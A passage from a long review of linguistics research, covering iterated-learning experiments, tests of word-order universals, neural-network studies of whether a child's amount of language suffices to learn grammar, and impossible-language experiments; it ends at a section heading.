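Laboratory experiments can quickly test what repeated learning does to a language. In *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008) asked 80 students to learn an "alien" language. It had words for 27 pictures, each showing a black, blue or red square, circle or triangle that moved horizontally, bounced or spiralled. The students were arranged in chains of ten. Each student saw about half of the pictures with their words, then had to give the words for all 27. The first student in each chain learned random words, and each later student learned from the previous student's answers. Nobody knew that the words came from another participant, and many didn't notice that the test included pictures they hadn't seen.

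A language of 27 unrelated words can't survive this. With 14 pictures shown, a learner has a 48% chance of never seeing any particular one, and then has to guess its word. Suppose instead that each word has a part for colour, a part for shape and a part for movement. The learner then needs only nine parts. Nine of the pictures are red, so the chance of seeing no red picture at all, and thus never meeting the part for "red", is

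C(18, 14) / C(27, 14) = 3,060 / 20,058,300 = 1/6,555

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n.

At first, the languages became easier to learn by shrinking from 27 words to between two and five. Kirby and colleagues measured error on a scale from 0, when a learner's words matched the previous learner's exactly, to 1, when they were as different as possible. Across four chains, error fell by 0.75 on average. Towards the end of some chains, learners reproduced every word correctly, even for pictures they had not seen in training. In one chain, anything that moved horizontally was "tuge" and anything that spiralled was "poi", while the word for a bouncing object depended on its shape. This is a kind of structure, since similar pictures got the same word, but a speaker could not use these words to ask for a red triangle.

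Kirby and colleagues then ran four more chains with one change. If a word stood for several pictures, the computer removed all but one of them from the next learner's training set. The learners didn't know about this filter, which mimicked the need to tell things apart in real communication. The languages now kept between 12 and 23 words. Error still fell, by 0.43 on average, and structure rose again, but in a new form. By the ninth learner in one chain, the words had separate parts for colour, shape and movement, except "renana", the word for a bouncing red circle. So learning alone made the languages more systematic, but words with meaningful parts appeared only when the language also had to distinguish meanings.

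The participants were adults who already spoke a language whose words and sentences have parts, so they may have carried that habit into the experiment. Kirby and colleagues reply that the same kind of structure should then have appeared both with and without the filter. This shows that the habit alone can't explain the result, but not that the result would have occurred without it. The pictures also varied along three neat dimensions, which things in the real world often don't.

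Later experiments varied the set-up. In *Compositional structure can emerge without generational transmission*, groups of four people talked to each other about a growing set of meanings and developed words made of parts, even though nobody new joined. New learners are therefore not the only source of pressure towards structure. In *Sequence Memory Constraints Give Rise to Language-Like Structure through Iterated Learning*, Cornish, Dale and colleagues (2017) removed meaning altogether. Participants only had to remember sequences, and the sequences each person recalled became the material for the next. Over time, the sequences developed reusable chunks with statistical properties like those of language.

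These results favor the usage-based view, because memory and the need to be understood produced structure without anyone intending it. They also fit Lewis's account, in which the lookout and crew do well only if their flags distinguish east from west. They are weaker evidence against nativism than they might seem, because a word with three parts in a fixed order is far simpler than a rule about which auxiliary to move. Saldana, Kirby and colleagues, in *Compositional hierarchical structure evolves through cultural transmission*, later found that structure with several levels can develop in the same way. But here too a nativist can reply that the learners had human brains, and that any inborn preference for hierarchy would have influenced each of them.

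### Language models as the learners

Language models don't have human brains, so researchers have used them in place of the students. Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) had models play a communication game and passed the resulting language from one generation of models to the next. *From Signals to Structure* (Talebirad, Redman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the languages began with a separate signal for each whole object and developed signals made of parts over the generations, much as they did with people.

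Talebirad and colleagues ran a version without generations, in which two copies of the model GPT-5.4-mini played Lewis's signalling game for 200 rounds. There were eight objects that differed in colour, shape and size. In each round the sender saw four of them and described one in a three-letter code, and the receiver had to pick it out. By guessing, the receiver would be right 25% of the time. The researchers varied what the models could remember, and three of the arrangements gave these averages for the last 50 rounds:

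| What the models could consult besides the last 20 rounds | Correct choices | Structure score |
|---|---|---|
| A public table of signals that had worked | 83% | 0.00 |
| A private notebook each | 65% | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 66% | 0.35 |

The structure score is 1 if similar objects always get similar signals, and 0 if there is no relation. The most successful pairs had in effect memorized a list, like the receiver in Freeborn's game who knew every outfit but not the word "dress". The pairs with the most structured codes often used one signal for several objects, and the receiver relied on the four candidates to work out which one the sender meant. These are averages of only three runs, and the scores varied a lot between runs.

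Such reruns can't show where human languages got their structure, however, because the models had already learned from an enormous amount of human text, which is full of phrases like "small red circle". When they invent a code with a letter for "red", they may be imitating English. The students had the same problem, but it is greater for a model, which learned nearly everything about colours and shapes from people's words.

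### What languages have in common

Existing languages provide a different kind of evidence. If all children bring the same biases to learning, languages with no common history should resemble each other in some ways. In 1963 the American linguist Joseph Greenberg compared 30 languages and found that certain features go together. For example, languages with the normal order subject, object, verb nearly always have postpositions, which are like prepositions but follow the noun. Japanese has this order, and its speakers say the equivalent of "Tokyo in". English puts the verb before the object and has prepositions, as in "in Tokyo". It isn't obvious why the position of the verb should be related to the position of words like "in".

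Nicholas Evans and Stephen Levinson argued in *The Myth of Language Universals* (2009) that languages are too diverse for claims of absolute universals to hold. In some Australian languages, for instance, speakers can scatter the words of a single noun phrase through the sentence. Generative linguists objected that Evans and Levinson had compared the surface of languages, while universal grammar concerns a deeper level of analysis, as Verkerk, Shcherbakova and colleagues summarize in *Enduring constraints on grammar revealed by Bayesian spatiophylogenetic analyses* (2025). That may be so, but it would also mean that surface similarities between languages are not evidence for universal grammar.

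Greenberg's correlations, which allow exceptions, are hard to establish because related or neighbouring languages are not independent evidence. Spanish, Italian, Portuguese and French all have prepositions and put the verb before an ordinary object, but they inherited much of their grammar from Latin. Neighbouring languages also borrow from each other. A survey that ignores inheritance and borrowing will find many patterns that are accidents of history. In 2011, Dunn and colleagues reconstructed the history of word order in four language families and concluded that the correlations differ from one family to another. They argued that word order follows each family's own patterns rather than pressures common to all speakers.

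### Testing 191 universals

Verkerk and colleagues had far more data. They tested 191 proposed universals of the form "if a language has X, it has Y" using Grambank, a database of the grammar of 2,430 languages. When they treated every language as an independent case, 174 held up. When they controlled for common descent and geographical closeness, only 89 did.

They then used family trees of the world's languages to test whether the two features in each pair had changed together over time, comparing two models of history. In one, X and Y change independently. In the other, the chance that a language gains or loses Y depends on whether it has X. The second model was clearly better for 60 of the 89 universals, which is 31% of the original list.

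| Type of universal | Example of the type | Supported in both tests |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings of features | If nouns change form for subject and object, so do some pronouns | 24 of 30 |
| One word order with another | If the verb comes last, the language has postpositions | 24 of 65 |
| Word order with some other feature | If a language uses only suffixes, it has postpositions | 8 of 72 |
| Other | If possessed nouns agree with their owners, verbs agree with subjects | 4 of 24 |

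English fits the example in the first row, since it has "he" and "him" but uses "dog" as both subject and object. (Verkerk and colleagues call these universals "hierarchical", but the term doesn't refer here to phrases inside phrases.) Greenberg also proposed the claim about languages that use only suffixes. It found little support, as was generally true of sweeping claims about a whole language.

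The small samples of the 1960s mattered less than one might expect. Verkerk and colleagues found that neither the size nor the regional bias of the original sample predicted which universals would survive. The number that survived also depends somewhat on method, since 67 of the 89 universals held up when they controlled for language family in a simpler way.

Dunn and colleagues were right that many correlations come from family history, but they seem to have gone too far in denying shared pressures, because the supported patterns have evolved repeatedly in different families and parts of the world. For the rankings and for pairs of word orders, languages moved towards the predicted combination somewhat faster than away from it. Such a difference can make one order common without making any other impossible.

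### Why verbs and prepositions match

All three views can claim some support from these results, and Verkerk and colleagues say that their analysis can't tell the possible causes apart. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology, where several of them work, goes further and treats recurring patterns as good evidence of human biases in learning and processing, and usage-based linguists would agree. For example, a listener may find a language easier to follow if the main word of a phrase is always on the same side.

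A historical explanation for the matching order of verbs and prepositions needs no such preference. Prepositions often develop from verbs. A verb that means "give" can gradually turn into a word that means "for", and if verbs come before their objects, the new word will come before its noun too. This explanation fits the convention view, since each generation only has to follow precedent.

Chomsky's principles and parameters could explain the match with a single inborn switch that puts the main word first or last in every phrase. But a single switch would make all the word orders in a language agree, and they often don't. Some pairs of word orders are strongly correlated, others weakly, and most of the proposed links failed the test. Many generative linguists say that universal grammar was never supposed to explain tendencies with exceptions. If so, Verkerk's result neither refutes nor supports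 universal grammar.

The patterns children prefer can also differ from the ones languages settle on. Home signers treated a mouse that goes somewhere the same way as cheese that gets eaten, which is an ergative pattern, yet ergative languages are in the minority. Bickel and colleagues, whose work Verkerk and colleagues describe, explain this by listeners' tendency to take the first plain noun they hear as the doer, which leads languages to drift away from grammars that make this guess wrong. If that's right, listeners' needs can override an early preference of speakers and signers.

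### Teaching people the rare order

To find out whether learners share the preferences seen in the world's languages, researchers can teach them an invented language and watch which way they bend it. One of the 60 supported universals is that if the noun comes before numerals, it also comes before adjectives. This rules out just one combination:

| | "two shoes" | "shoes two" |
|---|---|---|
| **"red shoes"** | Allowed (English) | Predicted to be rare |
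| **"shoes red"** | Allowed | Allowed |

Culbertson, Smolensky and Legendre (2012), in *Learning biases predict a word order universal*, taught English-speaking adults small invented languages in which the adjective and the numeral could each come before or after the noun. One of the four possible combinations was more frequent than the others. When the frequent combination had the adjective and the numeral on the same side of the noun, learners tended to use it even more often than they had heard it. They didn't do this when the frequent combination was the one that is rare among the world's languages, with the adjective before the noun and the numeral after it ("red shoes" with "shoes two").

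The learners' knowledge of English can't fully explain this result. It would explain why they liked "red shoes" with "two shoes", but they also liked "shoes red" with "shoes two", which reverses both English orders. The experiment is good evidence that learning itself contributes to the pattern, and counts against the idea that the universal is only an accident of history. A purely conventional account would have to treat all four combinations as equally good, but these learners preferred the two that put the adjective and the numeral on the same side of the noun.

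The finding that learners favour matching orders is compatible with both Chomsky's view and the usage-based view. Learners may favour these orders because of something specific to grammar, or because one rule ("the noun goes last") is easier to remember than two. This seems to be a preference rather than a prohibition, since some real languages have the rare combination and children there learn it.

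## Whether a child's quantity of language is enough to learn grammar

Researchers can use neural networks to test the central claim of the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, that general learning abilities aren't enough to learn certain rules from the speech a child hears. They can start a network from random numbers and control every sentence it gets, to see what it learns without whatever humans are born with. Laboratory studies in which people learn invented languages can't test this, because the participants already have whatever humans are born with.

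### What a network could prove

If a network learns the structural rule for questions from 30 million words of the sort children hear, then built-in grammar isn't necessary for learning that rule from such input. Children may still rely on built-in grammar to learn it.

A network's failure is harder to interpret, because the text may not contain enough information to determine the rule, as Chomsky believes, or the network may be bad at extracting it. In *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir describe an ideal experiment in which researchers would train a powerful learner that clearly has no bias towards the rule on a child's input, then look inside it to see what it had learned. Nobody can yet do all of this, so they use networks as rough stand-ins for a better general learner. As a control, when a network fails, they add examples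 of the pattern to its training text and train it again. If it then succeeds, it was capable of learning the pattern, and the original text is the more likely cause of the failure.

Success also needs a control, because a network can choose the right sentence in a minimal pair for the wrong reason. The 5-gram model can serve as one, because it considers at most the four preceding words and so can't follow a rule that depends on where a long clause ends. If it does well on a set of pairs, something simpler than the rule must be enough to solve them.

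### Ordinary grammar from 10 million words

Small networks learn a good deal of grammar. In the BabyLM competition, which began in 2023, teams train models on at most 10 million or 100 million words. Since 2025 the rules have also limited models to ten passes through the text.

*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compares the best entries up to the 2025 round with other small models. The top score on the BLiMP benchmark was 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. That isn't far below the 88.6% that individual people score, although people's pooled judgements reach 96%.

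GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, got both top scores. It learns partly by filling in blanks using the words on both sides, whereas a listener hears the words in order. The best model that only predicted the next word got 75% after training on 100 million words.

Despite the competition's name, the BabyLM winners were also trained mostly on text other than speech to children. Two-thirds of GPT-BERT's training text came from outside the competition's own collection, and only about a tenth was speech to children. The 2025 winner among models trained on 10 million words used none. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) describes it as a model trained to fill in blanks, with the choice of hidden words changing during training. Nearly all of this work is on English, though the 2026 round, which Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) announced in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes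 Multilingual*, adds Dutch and Chinese.

Most of BLiMP covers patterns that appear in any large sample of English, so these scores are weak evidence about Chomsky's argument, which concerns patterns that are very rare. A more relevant BabyLM test gives a network examples that fit two rules, one about grammar ("is the main verb in the '-ing' form?") and one about the surface ("does 'the' come before 'a'?"). It then checks which rule the network adopted. In the first round, most entries adopted the surface rule, and the winner on 100 million words leaned only weakly towards the grammatical one.

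### How rare is rare?

By Legate and Yang's count, the questions that decide between the linear and the structural rule make up less than 0.1% of the sentences children hear. That looks like nothing, but children hear a lot of sentences. At five words an utterance:

- 10 million words make 2 million utterances.
- 0.1% of 2 million utterances is 2,000 deciding questions.

Over three years, that is nearly two a day. Yang and colleagues (the lead author is a different Yang) got a higher rate, 0.22%, when they searched a large collection of text by computer, but they set the search to err on the side of overcounting. At that rate, their version of a child's first 10 million words, which has 1.4 million sentences, would contain about 3,100 such sentences.

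Children hear no direct evidence for some rules of grammar. English speakers can shorten "Who do you want to kiss?" to "Who do you wanna kiss?", but they can't shorten "Who do you want to laugh?" to "Who do you wanna laugh?" No sentence directly shows a child that the second contraction is wrong, so hearing more speech can help only indirectly, through what it shows about other constructions.

### Four rules on a child's ration of text

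Yang and colleagues built PoSH-Bench (for "poverty of the stimulus hypothesis") to test four rules that nativists have used in the argument:

| Rule | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Question formation | Will the man who did read the book leave? | Did the man who read the book will leave? |
| Islands | Who did he trust after seeing Jack? | Who did he trust Jack after seeing? |
| Binding | The boy said the girl likes herself. | The boy said the girl likes himself. |
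| "Wanna" | When do you wanna laugh? | Who do you wanna laugh? |

An island is a part of a sentence that a question word can't come from. In the rejected example, "who" would have to come from inside the phrase "after seeing", as the person somebody saw. Binding determines which noun a word like "himself" can refer to. The benchmark divides the four rules into nine types, each with 500 minimal pairs. All the vocabulary is common in both child-oriented text and Wikipedia, and the large commercial model GPT-5.4 picks the right sentence over 90% of the time on every type, so the pairs seem sound.

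The researchers built training collections of 10, 30, 50 and 100 million words. About three-quarters of the text in the three smaller collections is transcribed speech, including talk to children, ordinary conversation and film subtitles. The rest is mostly simple stories and easy encyclopedia articles. The researchers deleted the direct positive evidence for question formation and binding from these three collections. They trained Transformers, LSTMs (an older kind of network that reads one word at a time and keeps a running memory) and 5-gram models. The figures for the Transformers and LSTMs are averages of three training runs. Random guessing would score 50%.

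| | 10 million words | 30 million | 50 million | 100 million (nothing deleted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Islands:** Transformer | 68% | 72% | 72% | 82% |
| LSTM | 75% | 79% | 83% | 83% |
| 5-gram | 58% | 61% | 61% | 64% |
| **Question formation:** Transformer | 56% | 55% | 54% | 52% |
| LSTM | 53% | 51% | 46% | 45% |
| 5-gram | 61% | 57% | 57% | 58% |
| **Binding:** Transformer | 53% | 58% | 65% | 73% |
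| LSTM | 50% | 52% | 55% | 76% |
| 5-gram | 45% | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| **"Wanna":** Transformer | 78% | 70% | 85% | 92% |
| LSTM | 65% | 78% | 64% | 82% |
| 5-gram | 77% | 80% | 75% | 74% |

Yang and colleagues stress that the Transformer scores above chance on all four rules after 10 million words, and they conclude that it can extract hierarchical regularities from indirect evidence. The 5-gram scores make this conclusion doubtful for some of the rules.

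On question formation, the Transformer gets no better with ten times the text, and the 5-gram model beats it at every size. The 5-gram model can't be finding the main clause's auxiliary, because there is often a whole clause in between. It must be relying on which words tend to occur side by side, and the Transformer's 56% could easily come from the same thing. Children between about four and a half and six get 80% of such questions right. Their task is different, since they have to produce the question, but the networks show no sign of approaching that accuracy.

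The "wanna" pairs are often very short. In "Who do you wanna laugh?" four words come before "laugh", so the 5-gram model can use all of them. The Transformer does no better than the 5-gram model at 10 million words, worse at 30 million, and better only from 50 million on.

The island score is an average of three very different results. After 10 million words, the Transformer gets 94% on questions formed out of a clause with "whether", 74% on those formed out of a phrase like "after seeing", and 37% on those formed out of a relative clause, such as "What did Ruth who helped like the girl?" Many of the "whether" pairs contrast "whether" with "that", a much more common word, and the 5-gram model gets 77% of them, so a preference for common words probably explains part of the Transformer's success. Chang and colleagues (2025) tested models trained on 10 to 100 million words of BabyLM text more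 strictly and found that they hadn't learned the "whether" or "after seeing" restrictions. At 37%, the Transformer usually preferred the wrong sentence. With 100 million words it gets 65%, while children go from 55% to over 90% at around age four.

Binding is the best case for the networks, because the 5-gram model never gets above chance and the Transformer improves steadily. As its training text grows, the Transformer goes from 61% to 91% on pairs like "The boy said the girl likes herself", but only from 45% to 55% on pairs that involve more structure. In "The girl said that the man who saw the woman likes himself", for example, the nearest noun, "woman", is the wrong one. The Transformer may have learned little more than to match the nearest noun, which would score about 50% on these harder pairs because the nearest noun is right in half of the patterns behind them.

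GPT-2 has the same design as the larger of these Transformers, but OpenAI trained it on about 8 billion words, roughly 160 times the benchmark's 50-million-word collection. It scores 79% on question formation and 95% on islands. A Transformer can therefore learn a good deal about both from text alone, but these results are no evidence that it can do so from the amount of language a child receives.

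### Taking the evidence away and putting it back

Researchers can find out what a network can learn without certain sentences by deleting them from its training text. Patil and colleagues (2024) removed every example of a construction, trained a model on the remaining text, and tested it on the missing construction, a method they call filtered-corpus training. They found that models can learn from indirect evidence, though the training text was written for adults. Misra and Mahowald (2024) studied the odd English pattern in "a beautiful five days", where "a" goes with a plural, and found that language models learn this rare pattern from related, less rare ones.

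Yang and colleagues deleted every question whose subject contained a relative clause, and every sentence in which at least two nouns or pronouns came before a word like "himself". They then checked by hand a thousand of the remaining questions most likely to be of the deleted kind, and found none that were. The same check for binding, the "himself" sentences, found six that had been missed, which suggests about 30 in a collection of 1.5 million sentences. For comparison, they trained other models on text with the deleted sentences put back at their natural rate.

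Returning them made almost no difference to the Transformers:

| | Evidence deleted | Evidence returned |
|---|---|---|
| Question formation, 10 million words | 56% | 55% |
| Question formation, 50 million words | 54% | 54% |
| Binding, 10 million words | 53% | 53% |
| Binding, 50 million words | 65% | 62% |

The number of deciding questions doesn't matter for these networks, although both sides of the argument over how many children hear assumed that it does. With binding, the Transformer improved as its text grew, whether or not the text contained the sentences that supposedly teach the rule, so it was learning from something else. This weakens any estimate of a child's evidence that relies on counting deciding sentences. With question formation, neither the deciding questions nor the rest of the 50 million words helped the Transformer.

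The type of text may matter more than the amount. Transformers trained on Wikipedia did slightly better on question formation than those trained on the child-oriented collection, scoring 61% after 10 million words, perhaps because Wikipedia's sentences average 23 words and the collection's only seven. But the Wikipedia-trained models scored only 26% on "wanna", which Wikipedia's writers rarely use.

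### The same sentences, a different task

What a network learns also depends on what its training rewards. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018) trained networks to turn statements into questions, and the networks learned the linear rule. In a later paper (2020), they found that networks with a built-in tree structure were more likely to learn the structural rule, though the outcome depended on a combination of factors. Yedetore and colleagues (2023) trained LSTMs and Transformers on about 9.6 million words of real conversation with children, and these networks also failed to learn the structural rule.

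Ahuja and colleagues (2025) kept McCoy's sentences but changed the task to ordinary next-word prediction. Futrell and Mahowald report that the models now learned the structural rule. A likely reason is that a network trained to convert statements into questions is scored only on the question, and moving the first auxiliary usually produces the right one. A network trained to predict every word is also scored on the statements, and grouping words into phrases helps predict those. Training therefore favors representing phrases even before the network reaches a question. Futrell and Mahowald compare this to Bayesian learning, in which evidence from one part of a language makes a hypothesis about another part more probable.

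This weakens the conclusion that many people drew from the early failures, since the task partly caused them. Prediction is probably closer to what children do than converting statements into questions. But Ahuja and colleagues used artificial sentences. The Transformers in PoSH-Bench also predicted the next word, yet they failed to learn this rule from realistic text, so a better task isn't enough on its own.

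Yedetore and Kim (2024) found that Transformers were more likely to generalise by structure when their training included what the sentences mean, so networks trained only on text may lack something useful that children have.

### Giving the network a head start

If networks lack the right bias, researchers can try to supply one. Yang and colleagues tested three additions to a small Transformer trained on 10 million words.

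- **Practice with brackets.** Before it saw any English, the network trained on strings in which every opening bracket needs a matching closing one. This gives it some experience of nesting but tells it nothing about language.
- **Sentence trees.** Software worked out the grammatical structure of every training sentence, and the training pushed the network to give more weight to words that were close together in that structure. This is the strongest of the three biases, and the nearest to a child who is born knowing how to find phrases.
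- **A short memory that grows.** The network started with a penalty on attending to distant words, which shrank by a factor of 0.6 with each pass through the text. By the tenth pass it was only 1% of its original size. The idea comes from the psychologist Elissa Newport, who proposed that young children's limited memory helps them learn grammar because it filters out complexity.

On BLiMP and two other broad tests of grammar, the network with sentence trees did best and the one with the growing memory came next. On PoSH-Bench the differences were much smaller and less consistent. Sentence trees helped with question formation and binding but not with islands. Combining the trees with the growing memory improved performance on islands.

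A network can get help with the structure of every sentence and still not learn the rules that depend on structure, because knowing how words group isn't the same as knowing which auxiliary to move. Berwick and colleagues faced a similar problem, since Merge builds the phrases but they needed extra principles to get the right question. The network's result gives some support to nativists who think children need several specific constraints, and less to those who hope a general bias toward hierarchy will be enough. But it covers only one way of building in each bias and one size of training text.

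Researchers can also put a more detailed theory into a network. McCoy and Griffiths (2025) distilled a Bayesian prior, a set of expectations about which languages are likely, into a network before training it on the language it had to learn. McCoy's experiment on syllables took the same general approach. A good way to test a particular version of universal grammar would be to put it into a network and see whether the network does well on PoSH-Bench after 10 million words.

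### The argument over question words

Islands are also the subject of a longer-running dispute. Wilcox, Futrell and Levy (2024), in *Using Computational Models to Test Syntactic Learnability*, tested whether networks had learned the link between a question word (the filler) and the place in the sentence where something is missing (the gap). They worked with sets of four sentences:

| | Nothing missing | Gap after "devoured" |
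|---|---|---|
| **With "that"** | I know that the lion devoured the gazelle yesterday. | I know that the lion devoured yesterday. (bad) |
| **With "what"** | I know what the lion devoured the gazelle yesterday. (bad) | I know what the lion devoured yesterday. |

If a network has learned the link, "what" should make "the gazelle" more surprising and "yesterday" less surprising right after "devoured". Inside an island, where a gap isn't allowed, "what" should make no difference to either.

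Researchers tested two LSTMs, GPT-2 and GPT-3 on seven kinds of island. The effect of "what" fell significantly inside the island in 28 of 32 tests. By a stricter standard, which requires the effect to vanish, the networks passed 42 of 64 tests. The networks might have been losing track of earlier words in complicated sentences, so the researchers also checked whether "actress" early in a sentence still made "her" more likely than "his" inside the island. It did, so the networks were treating question words as a special case.

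The network trained on the least text was an LSTM, which had 90 million words of Wikipedia. At 30,000 words a day, a child would hear that much in about eight years. The LSTM passed 11 of its 16 strict tests, while GPT-3, with more than a thousand times as much text, passed 9. Wilcox and colleagues count these results as evidence against the argument from the poverty of the stimulus for this part of grammar. Their case is reasonable for the basic link and for several islands, but Wikipedia isn't much like conversation with a child, and children respect some islands years before they turn eight.

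Lan and colleagues replied that anyone who knows the rule for islands also knows its exceptions. A gap inside an island becomes acceptable in some sentences if there is another gap outside it:

- I know who John's talking to __ is going to annoy __ soon.
- I know who John's talking to __ is going to annoy you soon. (bad)

In the good sentence, John is going to annoy someone by talking to them. Linguists call the gap after "talking to" a parasitic gap, because it depends on the other gap in the sentence. Similarly, with "and", English speakers accept "I know who John met recently and is going to hug soon" but reject "and is going to hug you soon", which is the pattern in Katzir's example about the singer.

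The researchers tested seven models on thousands of such pairs, comparing the probability of "soon" and "you" after "annoy" or "hug". GPT-3 did best, but it was right on only 41% of the parasitic gaps and 72% of the sentences with "and". No other model scored above about 18% on the first or 30% on the second, which means the other models usually gave the higher probability to the word that made the sentence ungrammatical.

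Since "you" is such a common word, this test may be unfair. Lan and colleagues therefore tried a gentler one, which asks only whether "who" makes the gap *more* expected than "that" does. Suppose these are a network's surprisals, in bits:

| Opening | "you" | "soon" | "you" minus "soon" |
|---|---|---|---|
| I know who John's talking to is going to annoy … | 3 | 6 | −3 |
| I know that John's talking to Mary is going to annoy … | 2 | 10 | −8 |

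This network fails the first test because, even after "who", it gives "soon" a lower probability than "you". It passes the more lenient test because "who" shifts its preference 5 bits towards the gap. Nearly all the models improved under this scoring, but only GPT-3 and a similar large model, GPT-J, did convincingly well. The researchers estimate that a person would need more than 10,000 years to hear as much language as GPT-3 was trained on. A later study, *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025), reports near-perfect judgements of English parasitic gaps from GPT-4, so very large models can evidently handle them.

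Lan and colleagues then ran their control on a Transformer trained on Wikipedia. For each pattern, they added 200 sentences to about 90 million words of text and trained the network again.

| | Original text | With 200 extra sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences with "and": first test | 13.7% | 35.8% |
| Sentences with "and": gentler test | 56.7% | 97.2% |
| Parasitic gaps: first test | 1.3% | 5.3% |
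| Parasitic gaps: gentler test | 14.4% | 65.5% |

They tentatively conclude that the network could have learned the patterns if Wikipedia had contained enough evidence, and therefore that the evidence is too poor.

The improvement is large, but it may be weak evidence that the network learned the rule. The extra sentences closely resemble the test sentences, with the same "I know who John" at the start and often the same "soon" at the end, although they are simpler in the middle. Half have "who" and a gap, and the rest have "that" and no gap. A network could learn from these that "who" goes with "soon" and "that" goes with "you", wherever they occur, and pass the gentler test without knowing anything about islands. Lan and colleagues mention this shortcut and set it aside. The low scores on the first test also suggest that the network had learned something less than the rule. In PoSH-Bench,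 natural deciding questions made no difference when the researchers put them back, so the large effect of 200 template sentences here is suspicious. The experiment also used only one training run.

*Some thoughts on Lan et al. 2024*, a reading-group post from 2025, shares Lan et al.'s aim but questions whether a network can stand in for a good general learner when nobody has shown that it learns anything like people do. This objection is a problem for their positive conclusion more than for their criticism of Wilcox and colleagues. If a network has learned islands but not their exceptions, it hasn't learned what English speakers know, whatever kind of learner it is.

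The comparison with children also depends on the age at which they master parasitic gaps, which Lan and colleagues don't give. Adults have heard and read far more than an eight-year-old has. If people only become sure of these sentences in their teens, the relevant quantity of language, at 30,000 words a day, is roughly 140 to 210 million words rather than the 90 million in the Wikipedia text. Even if the text does turn out to contain too little evidence to learn parasitic gaps, Lan and colleagues leave open whether the missing knowledge is specific to language, as universal grammar would have to be.

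## Whether models learn impossible languages as easily as real ones

A neural network that learns English from text may have inductive biases that suit human language, or it may be able to learn almost anything. Researchers test which is true by training networks on impossible languages, which are invented languages with rules that linguists claim no human language could have.

In a 2023 *New York Times* article, Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull argued that people have a universal grammar that limits the languages they can learn, whereas ChatGPT and similar programs "learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". Bowers and Mitchell (2025) quote and defend this passage in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*.

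If language models learn impossible languages as easily as real ones, linguists can't learn anything from a model's success with English about why human languages are the way they are. Chomsky has compared such models to a theory of physics consisting of the words "Anything goes", which fits every law of nature and every impossible law too. But if a network without universal grammar struggles with the same languages that people can't acquire, nativists lose an argument. They attribute the absence of those languages to an inborn limit specific to language, and the network would show that a more general bias could have the same effect.

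### Making an impossible language

Researchers usually make an impossible language by running ordinary text through a program that alters every sentence. These examples follow the methods in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2024) but use whole words for simplicity. The capitals are markers that the program adds.

| Alteration | Result |
|---|---|
| None | They clean his very messy bookshelf |
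| Shuffle each group of three words in the same way | his They clean bookshelf very messy |
| Reverse everything after a random point | They clean his BACK bookshelf messy very |
| Mark a plural verb straight after it (the control) | They clean PLURAL his very messy bookshelf |
| Mark a plural verb four words later | They clean his very messy bookshelf PLURAL |

A harsher shuffle reorders all the words in a sentence, using one fixed order for six-word sentences, another for seven-word sentences, and so on. The harshest uses a new random order for each sentence.

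All of these changes except the random shuffle are reversible. Anyone who knows the rule can recover the original sentence, so a perfect predictor would reach the same perplexity on the altered text as on the original, and if a network does worse, the difference comes from the network. The random shuffle makes the text itself harder to predict. Ten different words can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and choosing an order at random can add as much as 21.8 bits of surprisal, or about 2.2 bits per word. That alone could multiply any learner's perplexity by 4.5.

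### From agreement to perplexity

When Chomsky and others made their charge, the only experiment they cited was by Mitchell and Bowers (2020), in *Priorless Recurrent Networks Learn Curiously*. They trained LSTMs on about 90 million words of Wikipedia, either unaltered or altered in one of three ways from a random point in the sentence:

- The rest of the sentence ran backwards.
- A random word appeared 23 times before the sentence resumed.
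- A fixed code replaced every later word with another, so that "barks likes apples" became "and copy Simpson".

Each network then had to choose between a singular and a plural verb. In the repetition test, the input was "The dog", a marker and 23 copies of "bark", and the correct next word was "barks". The networks chose correctly 79.3% of the time both on ordinary English and with reversal, 73.2% with repetition and 75.6% with the code. None of the differences was statistically significant, and Mitchell and Bowers concluded that the networks had no bias towards human kinds of grammar.

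That isn't enough to show "equal facility". The test covers only one grammar rule, and there were too few training runs to rule out a real six-point drop for repetition. Still, 73% is impressive for sentences with 23 useless words in the middle.

Kallini and colleagues tested the claim more broadly. They trained the smallest GPT-2 from scratch on BabyLM text, five times for each language, and tracked its perplexity on 10,000 unseen sentences. In the shuffle group, ordinary English was the easiest throughout training. The random shuffle was the hardest, followed by the shuffles that depend on sentence length and then the shuffles within small groups of words. Reversed English was much closer to its control, and moving the plural marker four words along made hardly any difference.

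Averaging over all the tokens partly explains that last result. Suppose a sentence has 20 tokens, and moving its one marker raises the marker's surprisal from 1 bit to 3. The average surprisal rises by only 0.1 bits per token, and perplexity by about 7%. Kallini and colleagues therefore measured the marker's surprisal directly. GPT-2 learned to predict the marker four words after the verb, but less confidently than when it came straight after the verb.

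They suggest that GPT-2's bias comes from information locality, the tendency for words that help predict each other to be close together. Shuffling separates these words. Such a bias would suit human language but wouldn't be specific to it.

### Counting words or finding phrases

The languages with a counted marker matter most to the dispute over grammar, because linguists widely agree that no human language has rules that count words. Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, objects that the experiment changed two things at once. The control puts the marker next to its verb, while the impossible language uses a counting rule and also puts the marker four words away. GPT-2 might therefore do worse on the impossible language just because distant links are harder to learn.

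Human languages are full of links between words that are far apart, but the rules for these links refer to phrases. Hunter therefore suggests comparing a counting rule with a phrase rule that also separates the marker from the verb. Here S marks a singular verb:

| Four words after the verb | At the end of the verb's object |
|---|---|
| He clean his very messy bookshelf S | He clean his very messy bookshelf S |
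| He clean the bookshelf with glee S | He clean the bookshelf S with glee |
| He clean it with a big S red broom | He clean it S with a big red broom |
| He clean the bookshelf that is S messy | He clean the bookshelf that is messy S |

This would be harder to carry out, because software would have to find the end of every object, and linguists disagree about some cases. Hunter doesn't predict how GPT-2 would do. The objection is still convincing, because Kallini and colleagues showed that shuffling makes English harder for GPT-2 but didn't show that GPT-2 prefers phrases to counting.

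### Two multilingual studies with different answers

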